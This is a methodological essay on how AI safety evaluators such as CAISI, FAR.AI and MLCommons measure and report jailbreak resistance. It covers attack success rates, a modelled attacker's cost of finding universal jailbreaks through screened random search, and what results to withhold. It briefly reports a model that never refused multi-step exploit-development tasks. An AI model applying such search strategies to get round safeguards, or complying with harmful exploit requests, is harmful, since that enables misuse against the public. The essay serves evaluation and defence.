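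Other items are harder to check. In describing its two safeguard benchmarks, CAISI doesn't name the classes of jailbreak or give the judge's error rates, and for the biology benchmark it doesn't give the number of requests. It's also unclear whether CAISI chose the best jailbreak using the same 30 requests that it used for the final score. In its tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, it used separate sets for choosing and scoring. If it didn't do so here, and all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 10% with independent results, the best would score about 22% on average.

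The choice of requests matters even more. CAISI separately gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing software exploits over many steps, and the model never refused. A low rate on 30 openly malicious questions is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could misuse the model in cybersecurity. CAISI makes this point in its summary, so readers who skip the charts will still see it.

OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is the share of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests that the model refused. Ignoring sampling error and scoring mistakes, this is an upper bound, so the model would refuse at most about 91.5% of such requests under the best attack. The remaining 8.5% is a lower bound on how often an attacker could avoid a refusal, but it counts as an attack success rate only if the replies contain what the attacker wanted.

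### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI also reports how much an attacker would spend. According to Timm and colleagues, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures appear to be averages, calculated by dividing the team's spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. If so, the team spent about $3,700 to find 63 jailbreaks for Grok and about $5,000 to find 18 for Gemini.

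A real attacker would stop after finding one. The report's Appendix B therefore models an attacker who works through the candidates in random order:

1. The attacker tries a candidate on 8 requests and discards it if fewer than 4 succeed.
2. The attacker tests a survivor on 103 requests in total, including the first 8.
3. If at least 75% succeed, the attacker stops. Otherwise the attacker moves on to the next candidate.

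A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of requests needed to distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 85%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the first and an 80% chance of accepting the second.

The expected cost is the product of four factors:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates searched × redundancy factor

If a share s of candidates survives the first step, the attacker makes 8 + 95s attempts per candidate on average. The number of candidates searched is the size of the pool divided by the expected number that would pass both steps. The appendix discounts attacks with middling success rates when estimating the expected number of passes. A candidate that worked on half the requests or fewer counts for nothing, and one that worked on 90% counts as fully reliable.

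Suppose an attacker on the bookshop's assistant has 1,000 candidates and pays one cent per attempt. If 10% survive the first step, each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average. If 50 of the 1,000 would pass both steps, the attacker has to test about 20 candidates to find one. The cost before the redundancy factor is 0.01 × 17.5 × 20, or $3.50. An attacker who skipped the first step and tested each candidate on 103 requests would pay about $20.60.

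The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. The appendix defines the similarity of two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding blocks common to all candidates. If ten equally good jailbreaks each have a similarity of one third to the others, they count as 2.5 distinct jailbreaks, and the factor multiplies the cost by four.

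This adjustment doesn't fit the attacker being modelled. Someone who draws candidates at random needs about 20 draws to find one of 50 successes among 1,000, whether or not the 50 are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one patch. The adjusted dollar figure therefore mixes the attacker's cost with the variety of the language model's weaknesses. The adjustment may help explain why Appendix B gives $206 for Grok in cyber, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, apparently a simple average.

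The dollar figures also depend on how the attacker screens candidates. Without the first step, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok, and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok remained cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking of the two models is better evidence than the amounts. None of the amounts includes the attacker's time or the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

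The launch post also describes a $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it defines a universal jailbreak as one that passes the threshold in any one domain, and FAR.AI found none that passed it in biology for Grok 4.5. A careful report would add "in at least one domain" wherever it gives the $58 figure.

### Why a minimum cost is a weaker claim

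The formula would divide by zero when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so Appendix B replaces the expected number of successes with three. It uses three because, if none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, the true share of successful candidates is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a working jailbreak exists in the toolkit, a random search would therefore take about 333 candidates or more on average to find it. Timm and colleagues convert this to a minimum cost of about $14,200.

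That number is only a rough guide. The first step discards bad candidates after 8 attempts instead of 103, which should make the minimum much lower, but the appendix gives $14,200 with and without that step. It also gives the same figure for all four models, though their prices per attempt presumably differ. Even an exact calculation would apply only to the average attacker. If the true share of working jailbreaks is 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100 candidates.

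A minimum cost is also an upper bound on vulnerability rather than a lower one. Better attacks can only raise a lower bound, so a high one is bad news for the developer that later research can't undo. A minimum cost of $14,200 is good news for the developer, but a cheaper way of finding jailbreaks could make it irrelevant.

The $14,200 figure applies only to random search with FAR.AI's toolkit. With the expert's list, an attacker targeting Grok 4.5 would try about 1.3 variants on average before finding a universal jailbreak, compared with about 16 from the random pool. An expert who adapts to the model's refusals might find a jailbreak that isn't in the toolkit, and someone who copies a working prompt from a friend pays almost nothing. So the figure isn't a lower bound on what attackers in general must spend.

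If random search finds a jailbreak for about $58 on average, the cheapest search method available to the same attacker can't cost more than that, so the measured cost is an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack. A report should give the result as "at most about $58 with this toolkit" for Grok and "no universal jailbreak found; random search with this toolkit would probably cost more than $14,200 on average" for the two models that resisted.

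### Failing and passing FAR.AI's standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has the same asymmetry. It requires that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks in its toolkit can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

A model that fails has a weakness that its developer could probably have fixed. Timm and colleagues built the standard around defences that other developers have described publicly and already use, and two of the four flagship models resisted every variant.

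Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model and covers only five domains. Timm and colleagues avoid overclaiming in their summary by writing that the two better models' safeguards "did not fail in testing here".

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Using it to exclude models would be reasonable, since a failure identifies a real problem, but treating a pass as a certificate would be a mistake. A buyer should also record the version and the test date, because FAR.AI plans to make the standard harder and developers may train their models on the attacks it already contains.

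### What evaluators withhold

Reporting every item on the list could help attackers, because a table of results for each attack shows them which method to try on which model. MLCommons and FAR.AI handle this differently.

MLCommons publishes each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap, its change in safety under attack. It publishes results by hazard and by class of attack only as averages over all systems. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow. For indiscriminate weapons, they never expect to publish more detail than the average. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts told them that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so they expect to publish those results in future, with margins of error. They also withhold the models and instructions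 that make up the judge, because developers could otherwise tune their systems to score well with it.

FAR.AI publishes the kind of breakdown that MLCommons withholds, including how many universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons it found in each named model, but it withholds the details of the successful jailbreaks. The difference makes some sense because companies can patch the hosted models that FAR.AI tested, whereas the systems MLCommons tested are all open-weight.

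Both organisations show more to approved outsiders, such as auditors in MLCommons's case and governments in FAR.AI's. FAR.AI asks applicants for their name, organisation and intended use.

Secrecy still makes the results harder to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless questions in a widely cited list of harmful requests because they could read the list. If it had been secret, readers of the results would have had to trust the measured rates. Outsiders also can't rerun a secret test on a new model or notice that a jailbreak has changed the meaning of a request.

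Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires open release of attack materials for this reason, but they object that developers could then tune their systems to the test. Both arguments have merit, but an evaluator can withhold the prompts and still publish the number of goals, the attempts allowed, the judge's error rates and the success rate of each attack under a neutral label such as "role-play A". If even those results would point attackers to a weakness that nobody can patch, the evaluator can give the full record to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's findings. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompts, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, would let the reviewer confirm that the prompts are those the evaluator recorded at the time of the test.
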